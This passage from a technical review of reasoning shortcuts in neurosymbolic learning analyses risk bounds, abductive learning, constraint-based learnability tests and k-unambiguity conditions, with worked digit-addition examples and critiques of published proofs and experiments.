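One ambiguous label is enough for the proof. If labels have more than one compatible concept vector on average, then some label with positive probability q has at least two. Suppose that, on inputs with this label, the extractor gives the intended vector probability t and another compatible vector probability 1 − t. On all other inputs, it gives the intended vector probability 1. The correct label for every input then gets probability 1, so the label risk is 0. The concept risk is −q log t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0.

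The threshold is exact because, if D equals C − 1, each label that occurs has only one compatible vector. Then p(g | x, y) is 1, and the shortcut risk is 0 for any extractor that gives the correct labels positive probability. The theorem is therefore the failure of identifiability expressed in terms of risk.

The paper's proof uses an extractor that gets the concepts wrong on every input, but such an extractor doesn't always exist. In example A, any model that fits the labels perfectly must get the concepts right on every image of a clear road, because only the clear-road concept vector leads to "go". The theorem still holds, since errors on the "stop" images are enough.

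An infinite concept risk may also be less serious than it sounds. Suppose 1% of the images in example A show a pedestrian and no red light. One extractor outputs (1, 0) with probability 1 for all of these and is correct on every other image. A second extractor assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong vector and 0.4 to the intended one on every "stop" image, which is half of the data. Both extractors have a label risk of 0 because their wrong vectors still lead to "stop".

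| Extractor | Share of images misread | Concept risk under the log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and wrong on 1% of images | 1% | infinite |
| Hesitant and wrong on every "stop" image | 50% | 0.46 |

The log loss rates the extractor that misreads half of the images as far better than the one that misreads 1%. The latter's concept risk is infinite only if it gives the intended vector a probability of exactly zero. If it instead gives that vector a probability of one in a million, its concept risk is only 0.14. A standard softmax output layer never produces an exact zero, so an actual network has a finite concept risk. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that a low label risk implies a low concept risk, but it gives no information about how many concepts a trained model will get wrong.

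### Bounds for restricted extractors

An upper limit requires excluding some of the extractors. Yang and colleagues do this in two ways, both modeled on existing remedies.

The first is *label smoothing*, which keeps a network from being too confident. They require that for each input the most probable concept vector has at most η times the probability of the least probable one. For every such extractor,

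expected shortcut risk ≤ ½ log(C − D) + log η + ½ log C.

The first term shrinks as the labels exclude more concept vectors. The second grows with the confidence that η allows, and the third grows with the total number of concept vectors, including those incompatible with the label.

The proof bounds the label's probability by a multiple of the intended vector's probability. If n vectors are compatible with the label, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits their total probability to √n times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all C vectors. Each vector's probability is at most η · p(g | x), so the label's probability is at most √n · √C · η · p(g | x). Taking logarithms and averaging gives the bound.

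In digit addition, an extractor that gives all 100 digit pairs the same probability has η = 1. Once the sum is known, its probability for the correct pair is 1/n, where n is the number of pairs with that sum. Its shortcut risk is therefore the average of log n, which is 1.81. The bound is ½ log 6.7 + 0 + ½ log 100 = 0.95 + 2.30 = 3.25, which is valid but about 1.8 times the actual risk.

Most of the excess comes from the term ½ log C. It remains even when each label fixes the concepts. In that case the true shortcut risk is 0, but with 100 concept vectors the bound is still at least 2.30. The same smoothing condition supports a tighter bound. Each of the n − 1 wrong but compatible vectors has at most η times the probability of the intended one, so p(y | x) is at most (1 + (n − 1)η) · p(g | x), and

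expected shortcut risk ≤ log(1 + η(C − D − 1)).

For the uniform extractor, this gives log 6.7 = 1.90, close to the true value of 1.81, and it gives 0 when each label is compatible with only one vector. The constant therefore comes from the proof technique and is not a property of smooth extractors.

The concept risk can be high even when the shortcut risk has a tight bound. The uniform extractor has a shortcut risk of 1.81, but its label risk is 2.79 and its concept risk is 4.61, the log loss of pure guessing among 100 pairs. Smoothing makes it harder to reduce the label risk, because every incompatible vector must keep some probability. Marconato and colleagues add that smoothing leaves room for shortcuts that divide their probability, such as an even split between the intended vector and a wrong one with the same label. Such a split breaks the condition because it gives all other vectors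 zero probability, but an extractor with a large η can come close to it, with a shortcut risk of about log 2 = 0.69.

The second restriction describes a network that has already learned something about the concepts from annotated data. Yang and colleagues call it the pre-training assumption. It requires that no wrong concept vector ever has a probability above ε, which leaves at least 1 − (C − 1)ε for the intended one. The bound is

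expected shortcut risk ≤ ½ log(C − D) + (C − 1)ε² / (2(1 − (C − 1)ε)²).

The second term measures how much probability the extractor may still give to wrong vectors. (In the paper, the multiplied-out denominator lacks a square on one factor of C − 1. The version here follows from the steps of the proof.)

For digit addition with ε = 0.001, the second term is negligible and the bound is 0.95. The intended pair has a probability of at least 0.901, and the wrong pairs compatible with the sum have a total probability of 0.0057 on average, so the true shortcut risk cannot exceed about 0.006. The term ½ log(C − D) stays at 0.95 even for a perfect extractor.

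The assumption is also very strong. If an extractor misreads a single pair, a wrong vector has the highest of the 100 probabilities, which is at least 0.01. Even at ε = 0.01, the second term is 49.5, so the bound is informative only for extractors that already read every pair correctly.

A developer does not know D or the expected label risk and has to estimate them from N training examples. For this case Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂),

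shortcut risk ≤ ½ log(C − D̂ + (C − 1)s₁) + 3B·s₂ + 2R + γ, where sᵢ = √(log(2/δᵢ) / (2N)).

Here D̂ is the average number of excluded vectors in the sample, and (C − 1)s₁ accounts for the difference between D̂ and D. B is the largest label loss the restricted extractors can have, which is log C + log η under smoothing. R is the empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available functions can fit random noise on the sample. The constant γ collects the terms from the earlier bounds that do not involve D.

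With N = 30,000, δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.05 and D̂ = 93.3, both values of s are 0.0078. R is 0 for the uniform extractor because it is the only function with η = 1. The bound is then 1.01 + 0.11 + 2.30 = 3.42, compared with 3.25 for unlimited data. More training examples therefore lower the bound on the shortcut risk, but here by at most 0.17. Yang and colleagues conclude that the risk itself also decreases, which their formula does not show. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, also object that the analysis offers no comprehensive way to evaluate whether a task is learnable.

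### Abductive learning

Yang and colleagues also claim that *abductive learning* has a lower shortcut risk than training on the label likelihood. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), an early account of the method, presents it as a way to directly use general knowledge written in first-order logic. A reasoning program supplies the network with the concept vector that fits the label and is closest to the network's prediction under a chosen distance function. The network receives no gradient through the rules, so the reasoning step does not have to be differentiable.

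*Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four images of digits show the numbers 13 and 73, and the label is their sum, 86. The program has to choose among 87 ways to write 86 as a sum of two such numbers, only one of which matches the images. A wrong choice becomes a training target, and later rounds can reinforce it.

The program revises the network's concepts only if they lead to the wrong label, so it leaves a shortcut unchanged. In a related result, He and Li prove that any extractor that minimises either the abductive loss or the likelihood loss also minimises the zero-one label risk. Both methods optimise for correct labels, not directly for correct concepts.

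The claim of a lower risk rests on two theorems. The first concerns the simplest distance function, which is always zero. The program then picks at random among all concept vectors compatible with the label. Yang and colleagues define the abductive shortcut risk as the concept risk minus the abductive training loss, and show that it is lower than the ordinary shortcut risk by at least

(log C / (C − 1)) · (C − D̂ − 1).

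For digit addition this is 0.27. Their explanation is that abductive learning trains on one candidate at a time, while the likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all candidates.

However, for any given extractor, the two differences subtract different losses from the same concept risk. The uniform digit reader has an abductive loss of log 100 and a concept risk of log 100, so its abductive shortcut risk is 0, even though it has learned nothing about digits. The theorem compares two ways of measuring a gap and does not show that abductive training produces better concepts.

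Random selection can still help, for a different reason. An unrestricted extractor trained on random candidates does best by spreading its probability evenly over all of them. In example A, it would give each of the three "stop" vectors a probability of one third. This doesn't identify the correct vector, but it avoids confident errors, and the concept risk is 0.55 if half of the labels are "go". A shared extractor gains more. When an image of 4 appears equally often with every possible partner, 4 is the only reading possible for every sum. Over all partners, random selection gives 4 in 13.9% of cases, 3 in 12.2% and 5 in 11.9%, so the correct digit is the most frequent target by a small margin.

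The second theorem covers other distance functions. If the program selects any given wrong concept vector with probability at most κ, the expected abductive shortcut risk is at most η²(C − D − 1)κ under the smoothing condition and at most ε(C − D − 1)κ / (1 − (C − 1)ε) under the pre-training assumption. Both bounds go to 0 as κ does.

A small κ means that the program nearly always selects the intended concepts, so the network is in effect training on concept annotations with a few errors. The theorem assumes this accuracy and doesn't show how to get it from labels. The accuracy also has to be high. For digit addition with η = 10 and κ = 0.01, the smoothing bound is 5.7, more than the concept risk of uniform guessing. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues with a proof that abductive learning reduces shortcut risk "by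 selecting appropriate distance functions", but an appropriate function is one that already favours the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues note that abduction isn't guaranteed to recover them.

### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested their account on digit addition. They divided the sums into an easy pool and a hard pool, then mixed them in different proportions to make six training sets of 30,000 examples each. The average number of digit pairs compatible with a label rose from 7.40 in the first set (level I) to 8.80 in the last (level VI). They trained each method five times and used the same test set throughout to measure concept accuracy, the share of digit images that the network read correctly.

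The comparison included four versions of abductive learning. One selected candidates at random. Another used the Hamming distance, which counts the digits that differ from the network's prediction. A third chose the candidate with the highest probability under the current network. The last used the probabilities of a separate, pre-trained network that stayed fixed during training.

| Method | Concept accuracy, level I | Level VI | Average over six levels |
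|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Loss | 33.8% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 39.1% | 7.2% | 21.3% |
| DeepProbLog | 22.9% | 2.8% | 31.7% |
| Abductive, random candidate | 82.2% | 31.6% | 54.0% |
| Abductive, Hamming distance | 80.6% | 19.5% | 51.8% |
| Abductive, own confidence | 89.6% | 4.0% | 58.0% |
| Abductive, pre-trained network | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Most methods did worse when the labels excluded fewer pairs, as the theory predicts. But the term ½ log(C − D) rises only from 1.00 to 1.09 between the first level and the last, while the accuracy of the version that relies on its own confidence falls from 89.6% to 4.0%, so the bound doesn't explain the size of the fall. DeepProbLog doesn't follow the pattern at the easier levels. Its accuracy was 22.9% at level I but 53.2% at level III, which Yang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Results also varied greatly between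 runs, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points for random candidates at level I.

Some of the low scores reflect failed training as well as shortcuts. At level III, DeepProbLog got 93.9% of the sums right but only 53.2% of the digits, which is what a shortcut would produce. At level VI it got only 25.4% of the sums right, so it had not fitted the labels either. Yang and colleagues use concept accuracy because they consider the shortcut risk impossible to compute directly. But MNIST has a correct label for every digit, so they could have estimated both log losses on the test set and separated label errors from the additional concept errors.

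The pre-trained network read only 38.24% of the MNIST test digits correctly on its own, yet abductive learning with its help reached 98.6% at every level. A weak digit classifier can be enough because it only has to choose among the few pairs that fit the sum. But pre-training adds knowledge about digits that the labels don't contain, and Semantic Loss, Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog had no such help. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a little concept knowledge helps a lot when combined with rules, but much weaker evidence that abduction itself is better than likelihood training.

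The version that used its own confidence collapsed, which fits the account of a loop that reinforces errors. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, studied such a loop in a controlled setting by training a linear classifier on fixed image features to distinguish cats from birds. The classifier's only supervision was the number of cats in each group of four images. For 24 images in six groups, 9,216 complete sets of labels fitted the counts. Their version of abduction weighted all of these sets by the probability the classifier currently gave them, rather than picking one, and used the weighted average as the next training target.

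All 96 runs matched every count, but 93 of them mislabelled at least one training image. Gao and Jiang also prove that, under their conditions, the labels stop changing once the classifier gives a total probability of more than one half to the sets that fit all the counts. They continued each run from that point in three ways, and none of the 288 continuations changed a label, so the feedback had locked in the errors while the classifier was still becoming more confident.

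Yang and colleagues' second task used the full BDD-OIA driving data, with 16,000 training frames and 4,500 test frames. A linear layer predicted the concepts from features that a pre-trained object detector had helped to produce. DeepProbLog reached a concept accuracy of 57.7% and a label accuracy of 69.0%. Abductive learning reached a concept accuracy of 77.0% and a label accuracy of 75.2% with random candidates, and 85.1% and 74.0% with a pre-trained network.

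These concept accuracies are averages over the 21 yes/no concepts, most of which are rare. The paper's annotation counts add up to about 56,600 positive marks. Even if these all came from the 16,000 training frames, the average concept would be absent from 83% of them. An extractor that always answered "absent" would therefore score about 83% or more on similar frames. Only the version with a pre-trained network did better than 83%. The other abductive versions may have scored higher than DeepProbLog partly because they answered "absent" more often.

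## How many labelled examples it takes to rule out a wrong mapping

The bounds of Yang and colleagues apply to extractors that spread their probability in restricted ways, and extra examples tighten these bounds only slightly. For an extractor that commits to a single concept mapping, we can measure what labelled data can do more simply, by counting the examples needed until only the intended mapping still fits the labels.

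A labelled example *contradicts* a mapping if applying the rules to the mapped concepts gives a label other than the example's. The probability that a random example does so is the mapping's label risk under the zero-one loss. If the labels contain no errors, a single contradiction rules out a mapping, so enough examples will rule out any wrong mapping whose label risk is above zero. A shortcut has zero label risk, so no example that can occur will contradict it.

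### The elimination bound

Suppose there are M wrong mappings, and a random example contradicts each of them with probability at least k. A given wrong mapping survives N independent examples with probability at most (1 − k)^N, which is no larger than e^(−kN). The probability that at least one of the M survives is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, M · e^(−kN). This sum is at most δ if

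N ≥ (1/k) · ln(M/δ).

With that many examples, the labels rule out all M wrong mappings with probability at least 1 − δ. If k is zero for some mapping, no number of examples N can rule it out.

The earlier figures of 44 and 110 examples came from the same reasoning, but the 10% label error there was a tolerance that the user could choose. Here every wrong mapping must be ruled out, including those that rarely produce a wrong label, so k is the smallest label error among the wrong mappings, which depends on the rules and the data. k also affects the number of examples required much more than M does. Multiplying M by 1,000 adds only 6.9/k examples, while halving k doubles the requirement.

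In example A, 229 of the 256 mappings give the wrong label in at least one of the four situations. If the situations are equally common, each of these mappings fails on at least a quarter of the images. The bound then gives 4 · ln(229/0.05), or 34 labelled images, to rule them all out with 95% probability. Adding more images does not rule out the identity or the 26 shortcuts.

### Adding sums to example B

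Example B had 60 valid mappings because its data contained only two pairs, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2. If the data also contained a 5 with a 5, labelled 10, the reader would have to read a 5 as 5 and therefore a 4 as 4. It could still read the 3 and the 2 in six ways, so 6 valid mappings would remain. Adding a 5 with a 3, labelled 8, would force it to read a 3 as 3 and a 2 as 2, leaving only the correct mapping.

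These sums help only if they appear in the training sample. Suppose each new sum has probability 0.01 and each of the two original pairs has probability 0.49. All 59 wrong mappings fail on at least one new sum, so k is 0.01. For δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 · ln(59/0.05) = 707.3, which rounds up to 708 examples.

A direct calculation gives about half the elimination bound of 708 examples. Only the identity mapping remains once both new sums have appeared. The probability of missing at least one of them is at most 2 × 0.99^N, which falls below 5% at N = 368. (Subtracting 0.98^N, the probability of missing both, gives the exact answer, 366.) The elimination bound is higher because it adds up 59 failure probabilities, even though one example can rule out many mappings. Of the 59 mappings, 49 fail on both new sums, five only on 5 + 5 and five only on 5 + 3. At 708 examples, the true probability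 of failure is 0.16%, compared with the 5% used in the bound.

| Labelled examples | All 60 mappings still fit | 6 still fit | Only the identity fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 47% | 40% |
| 200 | 2% | 23% | 75% |
| 366 | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

Until both sums have appeared, a wrong mapping can have very high label accuracy. The shortcut from the original table for example B misreads all four digits but gets only the two new sums wrong, so its label accuracy is 98%. A reader that swaps only 2 and 3 gets 99%.

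The training procedure also has to fit the rare examples. In a sample of 10,000, the two new sums appear about 200 times. A network that reaches only 98% training accuracy may have learned a shortcut that gets those 200 examples wrong, even though the data contain enough evidence to rule that shortcut out.

Changing the mix of examples can help more than collecting more of them. If each new sum made up 10% of the data instead of 1%, 35 examples would be enough for a 95% chance that both appear, and the original shortcut's label accuracy would drop to 80%. But if the data contained 5 + 5 and never 5 + 3, five wrong mappings would have a contradiction probability of zero, so no number of examples would rule them out.

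### Learnability as a constraint problem

He and Li turn this kind of elimination into a general test. They consider only extractors that give two inputs the same value exactly when both inputs show the same concept. Such an extractor sorts the images into groups, with all the 0s in one group, all the 1s in another, and so on, but the groups still have to be matched to the right digits.

Finding the names is a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which means choosing a value for each variable so that a list of conditions holds. Each group of images is a variable, and its possible values are the concept names. Each labelled example adds a condition. For instance, if an image of 4 next to an image of 5 has the label 9, the names of those two groups must add up to 9. He and Li call this the task's *derived constraint satisfaction problem*, and its solutions correspond to valid mappings.

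Their main theorem is that a task is learnable if and only if this problem has a unique solution. If there is only one solution, any other naming produces a wrong label on some example, so a large enough sample will expose it. If there are two or more, labels cannot distinguish between them, so the concepts are not identifiable.

The test has to cover every example that can occur, because a small sample may leave several solutions even in a learnable task. In the extended version of example B, 100 examples leave more than one solution with probability 60%. Marconato and colleagues note that the test resembles their count of shortcuts, but includes only shortcuts that affect the concept risk on the training distribution. It therefore leaves out mappings that go wrong only on combinations absent from the data.

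For learnable tasks, He and Li also give a sample size. Let B be the set of concept sequences that can occur, such as the hundred ordered pairs of digits, and let κ be a positive lower bound on the probability of each. The condition is

N > (1/κ) · ln(|B|/ε).

Extended example B has four sequences and κ = 0.01, so with ε = 0.05 the condition requires more than 438 examples. The elimination bound is higher because it adds up the survival probabilities of 59 mappings, while this condition adds up only the probabilities of missing each of four pairs.

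He and Li describe ε as a limit on the concept error, but in their proof it limits the probability that the sample misses some sequence. The concept error is zero if the sample contains every sequence, but it can be large if one is missing. For example, if 5 + 3 never appears, the learner may misread every 2 and every 3, which make up about half of all the images. The condition makes such a failure unlikely and limits the concept error averaged over many possible training samples, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular model reads at least 95% of the digits correctly.

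The required number of labelled examples also grows without limit as κ approaches zero. In standard learning theory, the goal is usually a sample size that works for every data distribution. Here the sample size depends on how rare the rarest concept sequence is, which a developer without concept annotations may not know.

### What the grouping assumption supplies

Digit addition has an unlimited shortcut risk under Yang and colleagues' theorem, yet He and Li classify it as learnable. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows any extractor, while He and Li's class contains only the 10! = 3,628,800 ways to name ten groups.

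With so few candidates, very little labelled data is enough to rule out the wrong namings. Suppose all hundred digit pairs are equally common. The wrong naming that is hardest to detect swaps two digits and gives the wrong sum on 34 of the hundred pairs. By the elimination bound with k = 0.34, 54 labelled sums are enough to rule out every wrong naming with 95% probability. He and Li's condition requires more than 760 because their proof relies on every pair appearing, even though each wrong naming gives the wrong sum on at least a third of the pairs.

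N does not count the images used to form the groups. In the experiments, a small network first went through self-supervised training, which uses images without concept labels, and a larger one started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. According to the He and Li preprint, the purpose was to obtain the grouping.

The definition of the groups also refers to the true concepts, which the learner doesn't have. He and Li say that networks with self-supervised pre-training inherently satisfy the assumption. This is too strong. Such training puts images with similar features close together, but those similarities need not match the concepts in the rules. Handwritten digits separate fairly well by shape, but dashcam images could just as easily group by weather or time of day as by whether a pedestrian is present. If the groups mix two concepts, no way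 of naming the groups will identify both concepts correctly. He and Li list extending the result to more general extractors as an open problem.

### How much concept error can remain

Even when a task has several solutions, some groups may have the same name in all of them. Let L be the number of groups, and let d, the *disagreement*, be the number of groups whose names differ between solutions. The intended naming is itself a solution, so any group with the same name in every solution is named correctly, and errors can occur only in the other d groups. From this He and Li conclude that, with unlimited data, the concept error averaged over all the solutions is at most d/L.

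He and Li's main example is modular addition, in which the label is the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by a fixed base. With base 9, the digits 0 and 9 leave the same remainder and can swap names, so there are two solutions and d/L is 0.2. Base 8 has four solutions, because 0 can swap with 8 and 1 with 9, and d/L is 0.4. Base 10 has two solutions, but the second moves every digit by five (0 becomes 5, 5 becomes 0, and so on), so d/L is 1. They infer that the disagreement is a better guide to concept error than the number of solutions.

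The limit assumes that all the concepts are equally common, which the theorem doesn't state. Suppose 0s and 9s make up 60% of the images in the base-9 task. Swapping them misreads 60% of the images, so the average error over the two solutions is 30%, above the 20% limit. Replacing d/L with the share of images that belong to the d disputed groups fixes this.

Even with equally common concepts, the limit may be far above the average error. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* contains a small problem with the digits 0 to 3 and two facts, that 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that 1 and 2 add up to 3. If every digit must get a different name, eight mappings satisfy both facts:

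| Mapping: readings of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Digits misread |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 0, 2 | 4 |
| 2, 0, 3, 1 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 0, 1 | 4 |

No digit has the same reading in all eight solutions, so d/L is 1 and the limit excludes nothing. A solution chosen at random from the eight misreads three of the four digits on average, an error of 0.75. In the base-10 task d/L is also 1, but a random choice between the two solutions gives an average error of 0.5. These averages don't predict what a network will do, because training doesn't choose among the solutions at random.

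### What the trained networks did

He and Li tested the theory on MNIST and three other image datasets, using the ten classes in each to represent the digits 0 to 9. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds. For ordinary addition and multiplication, whose constraint problems have a unique solution, they used numbers of one to four digits. They report that models that fitted the labels well also recognised the digits well.

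For modular addition they increased the sample from about ten examples to ten thousand. In the tasks with high disagreement, more examples did not bring the concept error down to a low level. The printed confusion matrices, which give the share of images of each digit that the network read as each possible value, reveal what the networks had learned on MNIST:

- With base 2, the network read almost every even digit as 9 and almost every odd digit as 0. This reverses the parity of both digits, so the sum stays odd or even as it should. The labels came out right with almost no digit read correctly.
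- With base 3, it used only the names 0, 7 and 8, and read three of the ten digits correctly.
- With base 4, it used 0, 6, 7 and 9, and read four correctly.

(One entry in each matrix appears to contradict this. With base 2, for example, the matrix gives the digit 2 as correctly read 83% of the time. The preprint's code passes the base along with the two digits, and the matrix probably counts it as a third symbol that is always right. A digit that appears once per example as the base and 0.2 times on average as a summand would get exactly this 83%.)

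He and Li then trained one network on two bases at once, with 120,000 examples. Neither base 3 nor base 4 determines any digit alone, but together they determine all ten. Under base 3, a mapping must preserve every digit's remainder after division by 3. Under base 4, it must either preserve all the remainders after division by 4 or shift them all by 2. Any mapping other than the identity that met both conditions would have to move every digit up or down by 6, which is impossible for 4 because neither 10 nor −2 is a digit. The network read each of the ten digits correctly in 94% to 99% of cases. In the elimination bound, adding the second task raises the contradiction probability of every remaining wrong mapping from zero to a positive number.

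Bases 2 and 3 together are equivalent to base 6, and they leave a disagreement of 8 out of 10. With these bases, the network read images of 1 as 4 in 59% of cases, and images of 4 as 4 equally often. No valid mapping reads both as 4, so under any mixture of valid mappings the two figures would add up to at most 100%. They add up to 118%, so the network made ordinary label errors in addition to any shortcut.

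The last experiment used the BDD-OIA driving data, for which He and Li count 74,240 solutions and a disagreement of 15.

| Method | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Networks | 27.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepProbLog | 44.7% | 0.0% |
| Abductive learning, one candidate | 75.2% | 66.9% |
| Abductive learning, several weighted candidates | 60.9% | 88.4% |

These results do little to test the theorem, which describes models that fit every label. The concept scores also may not be comparable. An average accuracy of 0.0% over 21 yes/no concepts would mean that DeepProbLog got every concept wrong in every image. Its score probably comes from a stricter measure, such as requiring all 21 to be right at once. The 88.4% has a standard deviation of 0.00 over the five seeds, which we would expect if the network gave the same answer for every image, and always answering "absent" already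 scores highly on these data.

### Whether two digits may share a name

The networks trained on bases 2, 3 and 4 gave several digits the same name. He and Li's definition of the extractor class forbids this, because two inputs may have the same value only if they show the same concept. But neither the constraint problem they define nor the procedure in their preprint for computing the solutions includes this rule. In the constraint problem, every group can take any name, and all the conditions come from labelled examples.

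The published solution counts are correct only if the rule applies. The table compares them with the counts for the same examples when digits may share a name.

| Label | Solutions, all names different | d/L | Solutions, shared names allowed | d/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder, base 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Remainder, base 9 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Remainder, base 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 | 1 |
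| Remainder, base 6 | 16 | 0.8 | 320 | 1 |
| Remainder, base 4 | 144 | 1 | 16,848 | 1 |
| Remainder, base 2 | 28,800 | 1 | 19,531,250 | 1 |

The last row is the odd-or-even task again, where a shared extractor has 19.5 million valid mappings. In example B, the rule would reduce the original 60 valid mappings to 36. Adding 5 + 5 leaves 6 valid mappings, which the rule would reduce to 2.

For base 8, the number of digits a network can get wrong depends on whether names can repeat. If all names must differ, the solutions agree on six of the ten digits, so at least 60% of the digits must be right. If names can repeat, a network can read 0 and 8 as 4, 1 and 9 as 5, 2 as 6, 3 as 7, 4 as 0, 5 as 1, 6 as 2 and 7 as 3. Every sum then stays the same or changes by a multiple of 8, so the network gets every label right while misreading every digit.

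The rule can even make a task with shortcuts appear learnable. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* describes a task called MNIST-Half, with the digits 0 to 4 and four kinds of examples: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If every digit must have a different name, the identity is the only solution. If digits can share a name, two more solutions fit the examples. One reads the digits 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other reads them as 4, 1 and 2.

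The paper argues that restricting the search to one-to-one mappings loses nothing when the intended mapping is the only valid one. This is true if no other mapping of any kind is valid. In MNIST-Half, the intended mapping is the only valid one-to-one mapping, but some mappings that are not one-to-one are also valid. The paper's verification program can search with or without the restriction.

Even if pre-training puts all the 4s in one group and all the 9s in another, an ordinary output layer can still give both groups the same name. A developer who wants to rely on uniqueness should therefore allow shared names in the check, unless the network's design or training objective prevents them. Bases 3 and 4 together pass this stricter check, because the identity is the only solution even when digits may share a name.

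## When reusing one concept extractor makes labels sufficient

He and Li's sample size depends on the frequency of the rarest concept combination in the data. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, derive a sample size that works for every distribution of single images, but they assume that the same extractor processes all parts of an input and that these parts are independent draws from one distribution.

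In this section, k is the number of parts in an input and L is the number of values that each part can have. For the sum of two digits, k is 2 and L is 10. (The k in the elimination bound was a different quantity.)

### A condition on repeated values

Suppose every part of an input has the same concept value c. The rules are *k-unambiguous* if one can always work out c from the label in this situation. If β(c, …, c) is the label that the rules derive from k copies of c, the condition is

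β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

Addition satisfies this condition, because k copies of a digit c add up to kc, which is different for every digit. Multiplication does too. Exclusive-or violates it, because two 0s and two 1s both have the label 0. The odd-or-even task also violates it, because twice any digit is even.

Without this condition, no sample size works for every distribution. Suppose the data contain a single image, repeated k times in each input. If k copies of its true value c have the same label as k copies of c′, an extractor that reads the image as c′ has a label risk of 0 and a concept risk of 1.

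A rule can violate the condition and still have a unique solution on a particular dataset. Suppose the label is the remainder after dividing the sum of two digits by 12. Both 0 + 0 and 6 + 6 leave 0, so the rule is ambiguous. If all hundred pairs occur, the identity is still the only valid mapping, because this remainder fixes the remainders for bases 3 and 4, which together determine every digit. But if only images of 0 and 6 occur, an extractor can swap them without changing any label.

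### From label risk to concept risk

Wang and colleagues prove that k-unambiguity is also sufficient under their assumptions. Both risks here use the zero-one loss. The concept risk R_C is the share of parts that the extractor misreads, and the label risk R_Y is the share of inputs with a wrong predicted label. A simple version of the proof has three steps:

1. For two different values i and j, consider the probability that a random part has the true value i and the extractor reads it as j. There are L(L − 1) such confusions, and their probabilities add up to R_C. At least one confusion therefore has a probability of R_C / (L(L − 1)) or more.
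2. The parts are independent and the same extractor reads each one. The probability that all k parts fall into this confusion is its probability to the power k.
3. When this happens, the true values are k copies of i and the predicted values are k copies of j. By k-unambiguity these have different labels, so the predicted label is wrong.

The label risk is thus at least (R_C / (L(L − 1)))^k, which gives

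R_C ≤ L(L − 1) · R_Y^(1/k).

For two digits, L(L − 1) is 90, so a label risk of one in a million guarantees only that the concept risk is at most 0.09. Once the label risk exceeds 0.00012, the bound no longer limits the concept risk.

The actual proof is tighter because it uses all the confusions and not just the most common one. An input can't fall into two of them at once, so their probabilities to the power k add up to at most R_Y. For a given concept risk this sum is smallest when all L(L − 1) confusions are equally likely. The result is

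R_C ≤ (L(L − 1))^((k−1)/k) · R_Y^(1/k).

For two digits, the bound is √(90 · R_Y). A label risk of one in a million now limits the concept risk to 0.0095, and the bound is informative up to a label risk of about 0.011.

In some tasks, the concept risk is as large as the k-th root of the label risk. Suppose the label is the larger of two digits, all ten digits are equally common, and the extractor reads every 0 as a 1 but gets the other digits right. It misreads 10% of the images, but the label is wrong only when both images show 0, which happens in 1% of pairs. The concept risk, 0.1, is therefore exactly the square root of the label risk, 0.01. With k digits, the label risk would be 10^(−k) for the same concept risk.

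Addition behaves much better, because a single misread digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues call rules *1-unambiguous* if there is a position where changing the value always changes the label, whatever the other values are. Multiplication is not 1-unambiguous, since anything times 0 is 0. If rules are both 1-unambiguous and k-unambiguous, the concept risk shrinks in proportion to the label risk rather than to its k-th root.

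Exclusive-or shows why both conditions are necessary. It is 1-unambiguous, because flipping one bit always changes the label. With a shared extractor and independent bits, the label is wrong exactly when the extractor misreads only one of the two bits, so R_Y = 2R_C(1 − R_C). A label risk of 0 therefore allows a concept risk of either 0 or 1. For addition, k-unambiguity rules out a concept risk of 1 when the label risk is 0.

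For the sum of two digits, we can calculate a stronger bound directly. If the extractor misreads a digit, call the difference between its reading and the true digit the error. The predicted sum is correct only if it reads both digits correctly, which has probability (1 − R_C)², or if two errors cancel. Cancelling takes one positive and one negative error. This is most likely when half of the errors have each sign, and even then its probability is at most R_C²/2. Therefore

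R_Y ≥ 1 − (1 − R_C)² − R_C²/2 = 2R_C − 1.5R_C².

As long as fewer than half of the sums are wrong, this puts a useful limit on the concept risk. If 1% of the sums are wrong, the extractor misreads at most 0.5% of the digits, and if 10% are wrong, at most 5.2%. An extractor that swaps two equally common digits reaches the limit exactly. If all ten digits are equally common, it misreads 20% of the images and gets 34% of the sums wrong.

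### The number of labelled examples

The risk bound leads to a sample size. Suppose that at least one available extractor fits every label and that training finds an extractor with no label errors on the sample. Wang and colleagues prove that its concept risk is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples N satisfies

N ≥ C · (L^(2k−2)/ε^k) · (d · log(6Lkd) · log(L^(2k−2)/ε^k) + log(1/δ)).

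The constant C does not depend on the task, and the theorem doesn't give its value. To guarantee a concept risk below ε, the proof requires a label risk below ε^k/L^(2k−2). This slightly loosens the earlier bound by replacing L(L − 1) with L². Whether a predicted label is correct is a yes/no question, so standard theory for yes/no classifiers gives a number of examples that is enough to achieve this label risk.

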